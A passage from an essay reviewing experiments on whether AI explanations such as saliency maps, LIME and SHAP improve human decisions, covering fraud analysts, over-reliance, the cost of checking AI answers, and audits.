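The network's guesses reduced people's average error by more than a year and a half. None of the maps changed that error significantly, and the faulty maps were not significantly worse than the good ones. The average errors were still in the order one would expect if map quality mattered a little. Chu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of one year, so it could easily have missed a real difference of half a year.

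But two simpler approaches led to the same average error as good maps, 8.0 years. In one group, the researchers gave the AI a name, Pat, and a picture, and told people that Pat wasn't perfect. In another, they showed a range of ages instead of a single guess.

Chu and colleagues also measured people's trust in the network by how close their guesses were to the network's, and the faulty maps did not significantly reduce it either. People rated the good maps 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the random ones 4.71. Some participants noticed the problem but went along with the network anyway. One wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

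This is a sensible way to use a network whose predictions are usually good. It would be dangerous with a model that was right about nearly everyone but badly wrong about a few people, because a strange explanation might be the only sign of an error.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for a few dollars. Two linked experiments tested professionals on their usual work. An online retailer used a random forest to score each purchase for fraud risk. Software approved purchases with low scores and rejected those with high scores, and analysts reviewed the rest.

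*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiment, in which three analysts reviewed purchases in three stages. The analysts saw only the details of each purchase in the first stage, the details and the model's score in the second, and the details, the score and an explanation in the third. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score according to LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for trees.

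Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under stricter conditions. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, half the purchases were fraudulent, whereas the real share in this group was 15 per cent. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real share and let analysts pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they could in their jobs. They also added two controls, one with randomly chosen features and one with obviously irrelevant features, such as the seconds on the purchase's time stamp.

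The second experiment also measured money. The retailer loses far more by approving a fraud than by blocking an honest customer, who may pay another way. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, the share of revenue lost is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{0.8\times\text{value of honest purchases blocked}+3\times\text{value of frauds approved}}{4\times\text{value of all honest purchases}}$$

The 4 in the denominator counts the purchase itself and three times its value in future business from the customer.

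| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Seconds per decision, second experiment | Revenue lost, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
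| With random features | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts less accurate, and explanations recovered five to nine points of the loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The analysts were still less accurate with the score and an explanation than with the purchase details alone.

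In the second experiment, the score made analysts more accurate, but no explainer significantly changed their accuracy or the revenue lost when added to the score. Random features did about as well as the real explanations. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower than the score alone. Since speed matters to the retailer, Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the explanations made things slightly worse.

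Accuracy is a poor measure here. Someone who approved every purchase would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. If all purchases had the same value, they would also lose the retailer $(0.15\times3)/(0.85\times4)$, or about 13 per cent of its revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition. On a smaller scale, analysts who used LIME in the second experiment were the most accurate but also lost the most revenue.

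Most of the time saved by the score came from analysts referring fewer purchases to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for each referral, and the score reduced referrals from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent of purchases. This accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase on average. The analysts also read slightly faster.

Explanations made analysts more confident. They were sure of their decision in 24 per cent of cases with the score alone and 36 per cent with LIME. They also rated the information much lower when the features were random or irrelevant, which shows that they could tell good explanations from bad ones. But neither their confidence nor their ratings had any visible effect on their decisions.

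Both experiments used the same three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order. By the time they reached the random and irrelevant features, they had seen three other kinds of explanation and, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect, may have learned to ignore explanations. The second experiment is therefore good evidence that these explainers gave these analysts little help, but weaker evidence about fraud analysts in general. The same analysts, model and explainers also produced opposite results for the score in the two experiments, which shows how much the experimental design matters.

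### Over-reliance

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations add so little. One is over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. If an explanation makes every prediction more convincing, people will follow more correct and incorrect predictions alike, and the two effects may cancel out.

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged reviews and answered questions from law school entrance tests. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Haag describes a similar result from a lending experiment by Bauer and colleagues, where LIME explanations changed how people weighed a borrower's characteristics and sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions.

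In two experiments, people seem to have mostly ignored the explanations, so over-reliance can't explain every disappointing result. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this. In the age experiment, saliency maps did not significantly change how closely people followed the network.

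Forcing people to think is only a partial remedy for overreliance on AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that used methods such as making people wait before they could see an explanation. People followed fewer wrong predictions but also fewer correct ones. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

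### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is often a reasonable choice. Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and people make that effort only if they expect it to pay. In a simplified version of their argument, a person checks when

$$p\times b>c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $b$ is the benefit of catching the mistake and $c$ is the effort of checking. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a correct answer earns one cent, it is worth only a fifth of a cent. An explanation can reduce over-reliance by lowering $c$, but it does nothing if reading it takes as long as solving the problem.

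Researchers asked 731 people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. It sometimes explained its suggestion by highlighting a path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The explanations made no difference on small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. They also made no clear difference on medium-sized mazes, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an improvement. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw highlighted paths accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggestion, and were more accurate overall.

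The format of the explanation mattered as much as its content. Some participants got the same path as a list of words, such as "left, up, right, up". The list took a lot of work to follow, and these participants accepted wrong answers as often as those with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistake obvious. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Raising the payment for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, as the inequality predicts.

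These experiments support the idea that effort matters, but Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, an advantage that LIME and SHAP lack. A list of features that contributed to a fraud score looks much the same whether the score is right or wrong, and making the list easier to read would not change that.

### Answers that people can verify

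Fok and Weld theorize that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. To support this theory, they classified 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

| Could people verify the answer? | Outperformed both | Outperformed both, but also without explanations | Did not outperform both |
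|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

Four of the five successes came from question-answering tasks, where, for example, a passage from a trusted source can settle a factual question. The fifth was the maze experiment. The other 24 results mostly involved feature attributions for tasks such as predicting reoffending or income.

The pattern is probably less clear-cut than it looks. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results of the experiments were already known. The tasks also differ in more than verifiability. A maze has a definite answer, while nobody can be sure whether a defendant will reoffend, even with unlimited time. Outperforming both the person and the AI is also the same demanding standard as synergy, so an explanation that helped people without letting them beat the AI would count as a failure. Lai and Tan's study of fake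 hotel reviews, for instance, is among the 21, even though heatmaps clearly raised accuracy.

If the theory is right, faithfulness matters much less for these decisions than Rudin supposes. A highlighted path through a maze that reaches the exit proves that a route exists, even if the AI produced its answer by some other method.

### Audits of models

Fok and Weld limit their theory to decisions about single cases. An auditor instead needs to learn something about the model itself, such as whether training has taught it to produce abusive text. An unfaithful explanation directly harms an audit because it gives the auditor wrong information about the model. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be useful for auditing even when they don't help with individual decisions.

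The experiments described so far offer little evidence about how much tools help human auditors. In the sparse-autoencoder test by Guo and colleagues, the auditor was a language model. Kaur and colleagues had human data scientists look for planted faults, but everyone had a tool, so the experiment could not measure how many faults they would have found without one.

In a fair test, researchers would plant a fault in a model, randomly assign human auditors to work with or without the explanation tool, and give both groups the same time and the same access to the model and its training data. If only the group with the tool could search the training data, for example, its success might be due to the search rather than the tool.

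### The missing experiments on simple models

Haag notes that post-hoc methods dominate the studies in the meta-analysis. The average gain of 0.09 is therefore mainly an estimate of what people gain from an explanation when they already have a black box's predictions. It provides little evidence about what people gain from seeing a short rule list instead of a bare prediction, and almost none about what SHAP adds for someone who already has the rule list.

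Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people made no better decisions with an intrinsically interpretable model than with post-hoc explanations. In one of them, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, some people could see the model's calculations. If the problem is that people can't verify a prediction about the future, a rule list has the same weakness as a SHAP chart.

Most of these experiments also leave out some ways a readable model might help. They give every group the same finished model, whereas Rudin's team on the New York power grid gained most from reading earlier versions and correcting the data. A model improved this way would predict more accurately, so the benefit would appear in the AI-only condition and an experimenter would not credit it to interpretability.

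To fill the gap, researchers could give people the same cases with either a simple model or a black box of similar accuracy. One group would see only the simple model's predictions, a second would also see the model itself, and a third would see the predictions, the model and a post-hoc explanation. The difference between the first two groups would measure the value of seeing the model, and the difference between the last two would measure what the tool adds. The black box would need only two groups, one with explanations and one without. If the differences are as small as Haag's average, each of the five groups would need about 1,900 people, which is feasible with members of the public but not with doctors or fraud analysts.
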